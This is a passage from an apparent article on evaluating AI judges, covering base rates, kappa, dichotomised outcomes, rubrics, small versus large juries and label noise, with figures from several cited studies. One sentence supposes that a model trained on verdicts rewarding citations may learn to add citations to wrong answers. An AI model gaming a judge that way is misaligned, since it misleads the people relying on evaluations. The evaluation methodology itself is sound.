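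People can easily confuse this 30% with the 80% of wrong answers that the strong judge catches. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed their colleagues making the same mistake with the signs of mental disorders. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a medical example that David Eddy put to about 100 physicians. In his example, a mammogram detects 79.2% of breast cancers and clears 90.4% of women without cancer. A positive result raises a woman's risk from 1% to only 7.7%.

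In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that clinicians can often make accurate diagnoses from base rates alone, so a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates would. A valid test, meaning one whose results are associated with the disorder, can still fail this requirement. They complained that published reports almost never gave base rates, which made it difficult or impossible to tell whether most tests were worth using.

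For a judge of AI answers, the condition follows from the two rates. When more than half of the answers are correct, following the judge produces fewer errors than accepting everything if

b / (1 − b) < TNR / (1 − TPR)

The left side is the number of correct answers for every wrong one. The right side is how many times more likely the judge is to reject a wrong answer than a correct one, which is 8 for the strong judge and 5 for the weak judge. At a base rate of 95%, there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so neither judge improves on accepting everything. The strong judge does so only when the base rate is below 89%, and the weak judge only when it is below 83%. When most answers are wrong, the baseline to beat is rejecting everything. The strong judge improves on that once more than 18% of answers are correct, and the weak judge once more than 36% are.

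Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives a real example from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. In a group where 45% of people had a condition, one cut-off on the MMPI's F scale classified 82% of people correctly, while assuming that nobody had the condition would have been right for 55%. In a group where 16% had it, the same cut-off classified 74% correctly, while assuming that nobody had it would have been right for 84%. A stricter cut-off raised the scale's accuracy to 84%, the same as assuming that nobody had the condition.

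These comparisons treat every error as equally bad. In the example with 1,000 answers, following the strong judge lets 10 wrong answers through and following the weak judge lets 25 through, while accepting everything lets through all 50. Suppose that missing a wrong answer costs C times as much as rejecting a correct one. The strong judge is then worth following once C is above about 2.4, and the weak judge once it is above 3.8. If C is 10, the total cost is 195 with the strong judge, 345 with the weak judge and 500 with neither. Somebody who fears missed errors should therefore use the strong judge, even though most of its rejections are mistaken. (If C is above about 86, it is cheaper to reject everything than to follow even the strong judge. As with Blackwell's ordering, better information is only useful if it can change the decision.)

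Vrieze uses invented losses to show how far the harm of an error can outweigh a base rate. In the example, about 1% of a group of patients will die by suicide, and an unnecessary hospital stay counts as a loss of 1. If a missed suicide is 1,000 times as bad, admitting every patient has an expected loss of 0.99 per patient and admitting nobody has an expected loss of 10. If a missed suicide is only 2.25 times as bad, admitting nobody has a far lower expected loss than admitting everyone.

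### Scores that adjust for the base rate

Researchers can balance the sample so that half of the answers are correct, or they can keep the sample and use a different score. The table applies five scores to the two invented judges.

| Score | 95% correct: strong, weak (gap) | 50% correct: strong, weak (gap) | Accepting everything when 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.895, 0.880 (0.015) | 0.85, 0.70 (0.15) | 0.95 |
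| Balanced accuracy | 0.85, 0.70 (0.15) | 0.85, 0.70 (0.15) | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69, 0.61 (0.07) | 0.85, 0.69 (0.16) | 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39, 0.24 (0.15) | 0.70, 0.40 (0.30) | 0 |
| Skill score | −1.10, −1.40 (0.30) | 0.70, 0.40 (0.30) | 0 |

A balanced sample gives the clearest result but requires checking many answers when errors are rare. Finding 500 wrong answers from a system that is right 95% of the time means checking about 10,000. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that discarding correct answers wastes labels and duplicating wrong ones distorts the sample. Wrong answers from a weaker generator are easier to collect, but Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch them more easily, so the gap between judges measured on them may not apply to the system in use.

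Balanced accuracy doesn't require a balanced sample, and it stays the same at every base rate as long as the true positive and true negative rates do. However, the true negative rate in the example depends on just 50 wrong answers, so the 15-point gap has a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points. Splitting the same number of labels evenly between correct and wrong answers would narrow this to about 11 to 19 points. Balanced accuracy also implicitly weights the two kinds of error differently. With 19 correct answers for every wrong one, accepting a wrong answer lowers the score 19 times as much as rejecting a correct one.

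Collot and colleagues recommend it for a particular purpose, which is choosing a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. If x is the true share of bad responses, a judge reports

y = (share of bad responses flagged) × x + (share of good responses flagged) × (1 − x)

When two models differ in their true share of bad responses, the difference in the shares a judge flags equals the true difference times Youden's J, which is the share of bad responses flagged minus the share of good ones flagged. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy shrinks real differences between models less.

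Their main example has 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a safety rule. Judge A flags 63 of the violations and 133 of the acceptable responses. Judge B flags 47 violations and 69 acceptable responses. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), while Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A judge that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy than either, at 91.7%.

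Collot and colleagues call Judge A the better judge, and it is better for comparing models, because a true difference of 10 points between two models shows up as about 6 points with Judge A and 5 with Judge B. When filtering individual responses, Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is preferable only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

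They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 70.7% for the highest macro-F1 and 67.5% for the highest accuracy. The simulated judges had random error rates, and about half were worse than a coin toss, so these percentages are a poor guide to choosing among competent judges. The argument also holds only if a judge has the same error rates on every model. Qwen2.5-72B would fall far short of this condition, because it caught far fewer mistakes by strong generators than by weak ones.

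Macro-F1, which some debate experiments use, is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is

F1 = 2 × (wrong answers rejected) / (2 × wrong answers rejected + correct answers rejected + wrong answers accepted)

A judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of zero for wrong answers, which lowers its average. The average still varies with the base rate, because the strong judge rejects more correct answers (95) than wrong ones (40). In the example, the gap between the judges at a base rate of 95% is less than half the gap at 50%.

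Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match if each kept its share of acceptances but the acceptances were assigned at random. The strong judge accepts 86.5% of the answers, and 95% of all answers are correct, so its chance agreement with the ground truth is 82.85% and its accuracy of 89.5% gives a kappa of 0.39. When half of the answers are correct, the same judge has a kappa of 0.70. Critics had already objected to this dependence on the base rate when Uebersax (1987) replied, in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, that their criticisms assumed one very specific model of how people make diagnoses. Collot and colleagues add that kappa suits comparisons between two raters, and that a correction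 for chance is unnecessary when researchers know the right answers.

A skill score measures how much of the error left by a simple forecast a judge removes. The simple forecast here is to give every answer the more common verdict:

skill = (accuracy − accuracy of the simple forecast) / (1 − accuracy of the simple forecast)

Both judges score below zero at the 95% base rate, so anyone who wants to minimise errors would do better to accept every answer than to follow their verdicts. The judges' assessments still contain some information, which would show if they reported probabilities instead of verdicts. Suppose the strong judge gave each answer it now rejects a 30% chance of being wrong, and each answer it accepts a 1.2% chance. Forecasters often score probabilities by their average squared error. Always stating the base rate of 5% has an error of 0.0475, and the strong judge's probabilities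 have an error of 0.0380, which is a skill of 0.20. The weak judge's skill, calculated in the same way, is 0.07. The original scores were negative because the verdicts turned weak evidence into firm rejections. Skill scores can also vary widely when the base rate is extreme, because they are calculated by dividing by the simple forecast's error, which is then very small.

### Two judges who agreed on 95% of pairs

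High agreement between judges can also come from the base rate. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models read the recent papers in a branch of machine learning and predict up to five ideas that later papers would pursue. For each idea, a search found the ten most similar later papers. A judge model scored each paper on whether it addressed the same problem, used the same method and carried out the specific idea. These scores determined whether the paper counted as a match.

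OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B judged the same pairs of ideas and papers. On one set of ideas by GPT-4.1, their verdicts agreed for 95.0% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.54. Only about 6% of pairs were matches, so random verdicts at that rate would have agreed about 89% of the time. If each judge passed about 6% of pairs and they disagreed on 5%, each confirmed only a little over half of the matches the other found.

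Among ideas generated by Qwen2.5-7B, about 15% of pairs were matches. The judges agreed less often on this set (89.4% of pairs), but kappa was higher (0.59), so raw agreement and kappa rank the two sets in opposite orders.

The disagreements matter for the final result because a set of five ideas counts as a success if any one has a match, and each set produces up to 50 pairs. GPT-4.1's ideas succeeded 75.6% of the time according to GPT-4.1-mini and 82.2% according to Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this difference may be a technical fault, since some of the Qwen judge's evaluations failed to run. Kappa also doesn't show which judge was right. In an earlier study of the same task, eight human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.135, so there was no dependable ground truth to check against.

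### Answers that the wording gives away

A shortcut is a feature of the question or answer that lets a judge predict the outcome without knowing the subject. It works like a base rate for part of the test. Suppose that half of the answers in a test are correct, but that the share is 90% among answers that cite a source and 10% among those that don't. A judge who accepts every answer with a citation and rejects the rest scores 90%. An expert who scores 94% is only 4 points ahead. Neither balanced accuracy nor kappa would reveal that the first judge used a shortcut, because the sample as a whole is balanced.

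Li and colleagues found a mild version of this. GPT-4.1-mini rated how broadly 832 ideas were worded, without seeing any later papers. Later papers matched 20.5% of the narrowest ideas and 40.6% of the broadest. A judge who knew nothing about machine learning could use that pattern to give better probabilities, but not better yes-or-no predictions, because most of even the broadest ideas had no match. The correlation between breadth and matching was weak (0.17), and part of it may reflect which model wrote the idea or its topic.

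Researchers can look for shortcuts by giving a judge only part of the material. Kenton and colleagues tested judges without the article, which shows how well a model can do with only the question and its background knowledge. The expert's lead over that score is more informative than the lead over 50%. Researchers can also remove known shortcuts by balancing correct and incorrect answers within groups. Zhou and colleagues did this for each problem where they could, so a judge who saw only the problem would score about 50%. Judges could still use shortcuts in the answers themselves, such as length or a confident tone.

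A judge has good reason to use a cue that also works outside the test, but the cue may stop working. If developers train a model on verdicts that reward citations, the model may learn to add citations to wrong answers, and the weak judge will then fall behind an expert who reads the sources.

### Whether balanced tests exaggerate the gap

One objection to balancing is that errors are rare in many uses of AI. If a system is right 95% of the time, replacing the weak judge with the strong one catches 15 more errors per 1,000 answers, compared with 150 more in a balanced test. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the strong judge catches 0.3 more. A developer deciding whether to pay for experts needs these figures, because a gap of 15 points in balanced accuracy could make experts seem much better value than they are.

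The objection is sound as far as the number of errors goes, but the cost of each error matters too. Fifteen missed mistakes in casual trivia may be a fair price for cheaper judging, whereas fifteen missed security flaws probably are not. A developer can allow for both by measuring the two rates on a sample with plenty of wrong answers and then calculating the expected cost per answer at the base rate in use:

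cost = b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR) × C

With b at 95% and C at 10, the strong judge costs 0.195 per answer and the weak judge 0.345.

This calculation assumes that judges behave the same way when errors are rare. But a judge who knows that 95% of answers are correct should need stronger evidence before rejecting one, which raises the true positive rate and lowers the true negative rate. A developer can check for this by running a smaller trial at the real base rate, with enough answers to include a useful number of wrong ones.

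## Coarse and fine outcomes

A teacher can pass or fail an essay, grade it from 1 to 5, or score it out of 100. Anyone who tests judges must similarly decide how finely to divide the outcome that counts as the truth, how finely the judge may answer, and whether the judge gives one overall verdict or a separate verdict on each of several criteria. These choices are independent, so a judge might answer twenty yes-or-no questions about an essay whose true grade is on a scale from 1 to 5. Each choice can widen or narrow the gap between a strong and a weak judge.

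### Cutting a continuous outcome in two

Suppose AI-written reports vary in quality along a continuous scale. The strong judge's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and the weak judge's 0.4. A researcher then picks a cutoff on the scale and records only whether each report is good or bad. The judges' estimates don't change, but both correlations fall.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen described the cost of this practice, known as dichotomising, in 1983. If quality and the estimates jointly follow a normal distribution, the cut multiplies each correlation by

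φ(z) / √(pq)

Here z is the cut's position in standard deviations from the mean, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and p and q are the shares of reports above and below the cut.

To see why, we can measure quality and the estimates in standard deviations from their means and call their correlation r. Reports of quality y then receive an average estimate of r × y. If we label good reports 1 and bad ones 0, the covariance between the estimates and the labels is r times the average of quality × label. That average is φ(z) if quality is normally distributed. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the labels have one of √(pq), so dividing the covariance by both gives the new correlation, r × φ(z) / √(pq).

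| Cut | Multiplier | Strong judge | Weak judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50/50 (median) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 90/10 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 99/1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The strong judge's correlation is always 1.5 times the weak judge's, but the difference between them shrinks while the chance error in measuring it does not. Detecting the gap therefore takes roughly 1.6 times as many reports after a median split and about three times as many after a 90/10 cut. (An extreme cut also creates a lopsided base rate, which shrinks a gap in accuracy still further.)

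The multiplier depends on assuming normality, which means that each judge follows quality equally well all along the scale. Real judges may differ at only one point on the scale. Suppose a third of an AI system's programs crash, a third run but contain a subtle bug, and a third are correct. An expert can tell all three apart, while a novice recognises the crashes but has to guess between the other two.

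| Outcome to judge | Expert | Novice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, buggy or correct | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| Correct or not | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| Crashes or not | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A right-or-wrong outcome can separate judges as well as a finer one if it distinguishes between cases that only the expert can tell apart. Dividing programs into buggy and correct keeps the whole gap between expert and novice, because the novice can't make that distinction, while dividing them into those that crash and those that don't removes the gap.

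### Level and order in a forecasting study

The way researchers score a fine outcome matters too. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) compared academic experts with students and online workers at forecasting an experiment's results. In the experiment, nearly 10,000 people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. The 18 versions differed only in how people were motivated, for instance by paying them per 100 points, giving money to the Red Cross, or mentioning that many others had scored over 2,000. The forecasters saw the average score in three versions and predicted it in the other 15.

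| Forecasters | Number | Average error (points) | Mean squared error | Rank-order correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 | 49,822 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| PhD students | 147 | 168 | 50,775 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 60,271 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 69,855 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 128,801 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

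The average error is how far forecasts were from the true scores, on average, in either direction. On this measure the experts beat the undergraduates by 18 points, the MBA students by 29 and the online workers by 102, and none of these leads is likely to be due to chance. The experts also beat these three groups on squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, and the groups finished in the same order. But the experts were not significantly better than any group at ranking the 15 versions by effectiveness, and the PhD students were significantly better at it than the experts.

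This is because many non-experts consistently guessed too low. If three versions score 1,600, 1,900 and 2,100, a forecaster who says 1,400, 1,700 and 1,900 is wrong by 200 points every time but ranks them perfectly. A quarter of the online workers guessed at least 200 points too low on average, which almost no expert did. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that this may be partly because the on-screen sliders started towards the left. Picking random numbers between 1,500 and 2,200 would have given an average error of 224 points, which is lower than the typical online worker's, even though random numbers contain no information about which version works best.

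The experts' advantage was in knowing the general level of the scores. A policymaker needs that knowledge to predict how much a scheme will achieve, but not to pick the best of several schemes.

The ranking test was sensitive enough to make an expert lead of more than about 0.07 over the online workers unlikely, so insensitivity alone does not explain the lack of a gap. The order was also predictable. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the rank-order correlation rose to 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers. Individuals in both groups were mediocre at ranking, and averaging cancelled out most of their separate mistakes. Some mistakes in the order hardly mattered. Giving the Red Cross 1 cent per 100 points produced an average score of 1,907 and giving 10 cents produced 1,918, a difference well within chance.

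Academic standing did not identify the better forecasters among the experts. Full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and having written a paper on a version's topic did not help. A short test worked better, at least for non-experts. One version paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its result from the 1-cent and 10-cent results they had already seen. DellaVigna and Pope used mainly the error on that forecast to pick out the most promising fifth of the online workers, whose average error on the other versions nearly matched the experts'. These workers also tended to guess higher overall, so much of what the test detected was a better sense of how high the results were overall.

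### Rounding, grading and comparing

A judge may also have to give a coarse answer to a fine question. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of this on 888,328 forecasts of world events from a forecasting tournament. When they rounded the numerical probabilities into the few broad bands that phrases such as "likely" stand for, the forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

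Rounding can increase a strong forecaster's error more than a weak one's. Suppose one event has a 2% chance of happening and another has a 12% chance. The strong forecaster gives those probabilities, while the weak one cannot tell the events apart and gives 7% for both. Their expected squared errors are 0.0626 and 0.0651. Now suppose each forecast is rounded to the middle of one of seven equal bands, the lowest of which runs from 0 to about 14%. Both forecasters end up at about 7% for both events, so the strong forecaster's error rises to 0.0651 while the weak one's does not change, and the already small gap between them disappears.

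For the two judges of report quality, making the answers coarse has a smaller effect than making the outcome coarse did. If each judge also has to answer "good" or "bad" by splitting its own estimates at their median, the correlations with the median-split outcome fall from 0.48 and 0.32 to 0.41 and 0.26, and the gap goes from 0.16 to 0.15. The judges are then right 70.5% and 63.1% of the time.

Finer answers help to separate judges in these calculations, but the scoring rule can undo that benefit. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 LLM judges on four tasks. In one, the judges said whether 250 statements were true or false, half of them true, and the best judge was right 96.0% of the time. In another, they rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, and the best judge matched the experts' rating exactly only 45.2% of the time. Always answering "4" would have scored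 34.8%. Any two judges that beat this constant answer were therefore within about 10 points of each other, and with 250 summaries the best judge's score is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

Exact matching is a harsh way to score a five-point scale, because a judge who says 3 when the correct answer is 4 gets no more credit than one who says 1. The correct answer here was also a rounded average of three experts' ratings. A score that gives partial credit for near misses might separate the same judges better.

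Grades are also less stable than yes-or-no answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues worded each question in two ways and compared the judges' agreement across wordings with their agreement when the same wording was repeated. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence and 5.7 on true-or-false statements. When the researchers merged grades 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the drop on coherence shrank to 7.4 points. More than half of the instability therefore came from the number of grades, although a different dividing line would give a different share.

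On another graded task, the gap between judges was very wide, mostly because some of them rarely gave high grades, a pattern that resembles the online workers' low guesses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models grade essays by learners of English. Two were decision models, a kind of classifier that chooses among permitted answers without writing any text. TypeSafe's Jev matched the human raters' grade 13.4% of the time, and Perplexity's Decider matched it 47.1% of the time. Human raters put 36.3% of the grades at the top two levels, while Jev and the three LLM judges in the main comparison each put at most 4.2% there.

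Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges fell furthest short on the criteria they marked most severely, and that this link disappeared once the researchers shifted the grades to correct for severity. The correct grades themselves depended on a rounding rule. Almost half of the raters' averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. Under that rule, the Decider graded almost half a level too low on average. If the researchers had rounded down, it would have shown no overall severity.

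A strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better, so asking for comparisons removes differences in strictness. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests comparisons against individual scores on a task where right-or-wrong scores are useless, because the judges saw only transcripts of problems that AI models had solved correctly. The researchers used the judges' answers to predict how well those models would do on harder problems. For 16 models, predictions from comparing two transcripts had a mean squared error of 0.26, against 1.01 for predictions from scoring one transcript at a time. Assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one gave an error about five times that of the comparisons.

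The way a model solves an easy problem therefore contains information that a right-or-wrong outcome discards, and judges recovered more of it by comparing than by scoring. In mathematics and science, however, comparisons did not beat the simple assumption in four of the ten half-year periods tested, partly because judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The experiment compared answer formats rather than strong and weak judges. If two judges differ mainly in severity, comparisons should narrow the gap between them, but if one sees distinctions the other misses, comparisons may well widen it.

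### Whole reports and single steps

Long pieces of work are also hard to judge because one small error may hardly affect the overall score. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each piece of work they took from AI research agents, which search for information and write reports. Their tests include 140 errors in the agents' reasoning and 200 in the final reports. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a failure.

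The models did badly when they judged whole reports or records of reasoning. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning errors. Choosing at random would have given about 50%, so the model probably gave most pairs identical scores. It succeeded on 34.3% when it judged one step at a time without a list of criteria. The same change raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 22.9% to 56.4%.

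Wang and colleagues also tried each arrangement with a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks separately before the marks are averaged. The table shows GPT-5.4's lead over two smaller models in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results.

| Errors and how the judge reads the work | Lead over Qwen3-8B: no rubric, rubric | Lead over Qwen3-32B: no rubric, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, whole record | 19.3, 36.4 | 22.9, 37.1 |
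| Reasoning, step by step | 30.7, 35.7 | 22.1, 34.3 |
| Report, whole | 21.5, 23.5 | 17.5, −1.5 |
| Report, passage by passage | 9.4, 21.3 | −2.8, 9.8 |

Judging in smaller parts improved every model but had no consistent effect on the gap between strong and weak judges. On reports without a rubric, it helped the small models far more than it helped GPT-5.4, and Qwen3-32B moved slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. On reasoning without a rubric, GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen3-8B grew by 11 points. Most other changes in the gap were small.

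Some errors are also harder to see in small parts. A step can look sensible even though the agent never reconsiders a bad plan, and a passage can be well written even though the report answers the wrong question. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught errors like these better when they read the whole, but caught missing evidence and stalled progress better when they read it in parts. A developer who measures the gap on single steps may therefore miss a gap that appears only in the whole report.

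### Whether a rubric can replace a stronger judge

A rubric may make a weaker judge good enough, because an expert decides once what a good answer must contain and the judge only has to check each item. If so, the gap between small and large judges should shrink when they use a detailed rubric.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's lead was larger with a rubric in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. In the step-by-step reasoning test, the rubric lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate from 34.3% to 21.4% and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that a rubric makes this task harder because the judge has to follow a long record, distinguish similar kinds of error and give several consistent marks instead of one. On final reports, rubrics helped all the models compared, but they usually helped GPT-5.4 more than the small ones.

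Those rubrics listed general qualities for the judge to mark. A rubric of specific yes-or-no requirements is easier for a small judge to apply. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind in *AsymmetryZero*. Most of them work for PortexAI, which runs an evaluation platform. Four AI models attempted 75 tasks, mainly in science and mathematics, and produced 245 usable results. Two juries then decided whether each answer met the same written criteria, giving 429 pairs of decisions. One jury had five large open models and the other had five small ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each jury decided each criterion by majority vote.

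The two juries agreed on 83.7% of decisions on average, and the small jury cost about 97% less than the large one. Agreement was highest on GPT-5.4's answers, at 89.6%, and lowest on Gemini 3.1 Pro's, at 75.9%. Much of that difference is probably due to base rates, since both juries gave GPT-5.4 only about 15% of the available marks and could often agree by failing everything. Gemini received 49.6% of the marks from the large jury and 37.3% from the small one. If these shares roughly match the share of criteria passed, kappa was about 0.59 for GPT-5.4's answers and 0.52 for Gemini's, which is only moderate agreement beyond chance.

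Adding up the criteria hid many of the disagreements. Between 70% and 87% of tasks received the same total from both juries, and the totals had an average correlation of 0.88. Opposite errors can cancel out in a total, and some criteria had fixed answers that needed no jury. The errors did not cancel for Gemini, whose overall score was 12 points lower with the small jury. The small jury would often be enough for a rough measure of how well a model did, but using its separate decisions to find or correct particular faults would give different results.

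The small judges also disagreed more among themselves. Their votes split three to two on 30.7% of criteria, compared with 8.9% for the large judges. One criterion required an answer to prove that a particular mathematical object had a certain property, but the answer only repeated the general definition of that property. All five large judges rejected it. The small jury also rejected it, but by three votes to two, because two judges accepted the definition as good enough. One changed vote would have reversed the small jury's decision.

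Looram and colleagues had no human verdicts, so they could not tell which jury was right when the two disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch had human labels. Apart from the essays, they used material such as chemistry answers, medical advice and dialogue, with nine sets and 5,003 text-criterion pairs in all. They ran 27 comparisons between Jev and three inexpensive LLM judges, and every judge read the same criteria. The LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev when they judged one criterion at a time.

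| Decision model compared with LLM judges | Significantly ahead | Significantly behind | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Decider | 8 | 5 | 14 |

The results changed little when Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the LLM judges with more expensive models from the same three companies. Jev was then ahead in 2 comparisons and behind in 4, and the Decider was ahead in 7 and behind in 6. A cheap classifier could therefore often replace an LLM judge without a measurable loss. However, of Jev's 19 original comparisons with no significant difference, only 8 were close enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The other 11 were too uncertain to tell.

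The judges often made the same mistakes, even where the scores were close. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the three LLM judges' answers for 84 graded verdicts in which Jev was confident but wrong. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, about twice the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven sets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

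This limits how much a second judge can help. A developer might let Jev decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to an LLM judge. With the inexpensive LLM judges, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off. It saved money, often more than half the cost of the best LLM judge. A rubric can therefore make a cheap judge a good substitute for a more expensive one, but both make mistakes that human graders of the same material did not.

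### What the written criteria leave out

The judges may share these mistakes because the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top grade. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred some possible conventions from the judges' errors but did not test them. The explanation also fails for one judge. The Decider read the same criteria as everyone else, but when it estimated a position on the scale instead of choosing a labeled grade, it matched the essay raters 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%).

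In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of human preference can be captured by written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgments in seven fields, including mathematics, coding, law, journalism and fiction. The judgments came from real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a programmer's change went into a project, or how many votes a story received. The researchers divided the judgments into 42 prediction tasks.

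Each task had three kinds of predictor. The first used only features that a program can check, such as how many software tests a change fixes. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to the text. The third learned from the criteria and also directly from the texts and human decisions. If the third predicted better than the second, people's choices followed some pattern that the written criteria had missed.

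It did so in every field. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and the uncaptured share reached 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. More criteria might have closed the gap, so Spangher and colleagues searched for them with four methods and estimated how much any undiscovered ones would add. They do not claim to have proved that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people share but cannot put into words.

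The predictor that learned from examples was built on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the models in the small jury. When a small judge fails to match people's choices, the cause may therefore be a lack of examples of what people in a field accept, rather than its size. A large judge with the same rubric may lack those examples too.

Readers may vote for a persuasive answer that is wrong, so a judge who ignores what a rubric leaves out may sometimes judge better. But experts also see faults that the rubric omits. If the ground truth comes from the experts' overall verdicts, a judge who can see those faults will score higher than one who only applies the rubric. If it comes from the rubric itself, an expert who rejects a report that meets every criterion but doesn't address the main question will score lower than a small model that marks every criterion as met.

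## Noise in outcomes and in verdicts

An answer key can contain mistakes, and a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Mistakes in the key usually make the gap between two judges look smaller than it is, and sometimes put the wrong judge ahead. Inconsistent verdicts can instead create a gap that closes once the weaker judge votes several times.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose the judges must say whether an answer is right or wrong, and a random share e of the labels in the key is wrong. A judge with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. Together these give

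measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a fraction e of its labels are wrong, independently of the judge's own errors. A judge who is right with probability p then scores e + (1 − 2e)p on average. The first e is the same for every judge, so it cancels when we subtract one judge's score from another's, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 20% of the labels are wrong, judges who are right 80% and 70% of the time score 68% and 62%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6. A perfect judge would score only 80%. If half of the labels are wrong, every judge scores 50% and the gap disappears.

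A smaller gap takes more questions to detect. If each judge answers a separate sample, the number of questions per judge is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' expected scores and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a gap where there is none at 5%, and the 0.8416 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one.

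| | All labels correct | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge's score | 80% | 68% |
| Weak judge's score | 70% | 62% |
| Questions needed per judge | 294 | 991 |

Giving both judges the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, because only those that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the weak judge also misses every question the strong judge misses, about 80 questions are enough when all the labels are correct. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about 220 are needed, because a wrong label credits the judge that answered incorrectly.

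A researcher who knows e can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the score and dividing by 1 − 2e. This restores the 10-point gap on average, but it widens the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. A similar limit applies when an LLM produces the labels and researchers use a few trustworthy labels to correct for its biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the LLM is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no such correction can reduce the number of trustworthy labels needed by more than half.

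Labels can also be wrong more often in one direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) gives the example of a labeler that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. If a share θ of the answers is correct, this labeler passes a share of 0.3 + 0.6θ, which overestimates θ when θ is below 75% and underestimates it when θ is above 75%.

Scoring other judges against those labels shrinks a difference in true positive rates to 80% of its real size and a difference in true negative rates to 40%. Suppose half of the answers are correct. A strong judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, while a weak judge accepts 90% and rejects 70%. Their true accuracies are 85% and 80%, but both score 70% against these labels. Lenient labels therefore shrink a strong judge's lead most when it comes from catching wrong answers,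 as it often does.

### When the key shares the weak judge's mistakes

Random errors shrink the gap but do not change which judge is ahead, unless the sample is small. Errors that the key has in common with one of the judges can. If q is the share of questions on which the judge and the key are both wrong, then

measured accuracy = a − e + 2q

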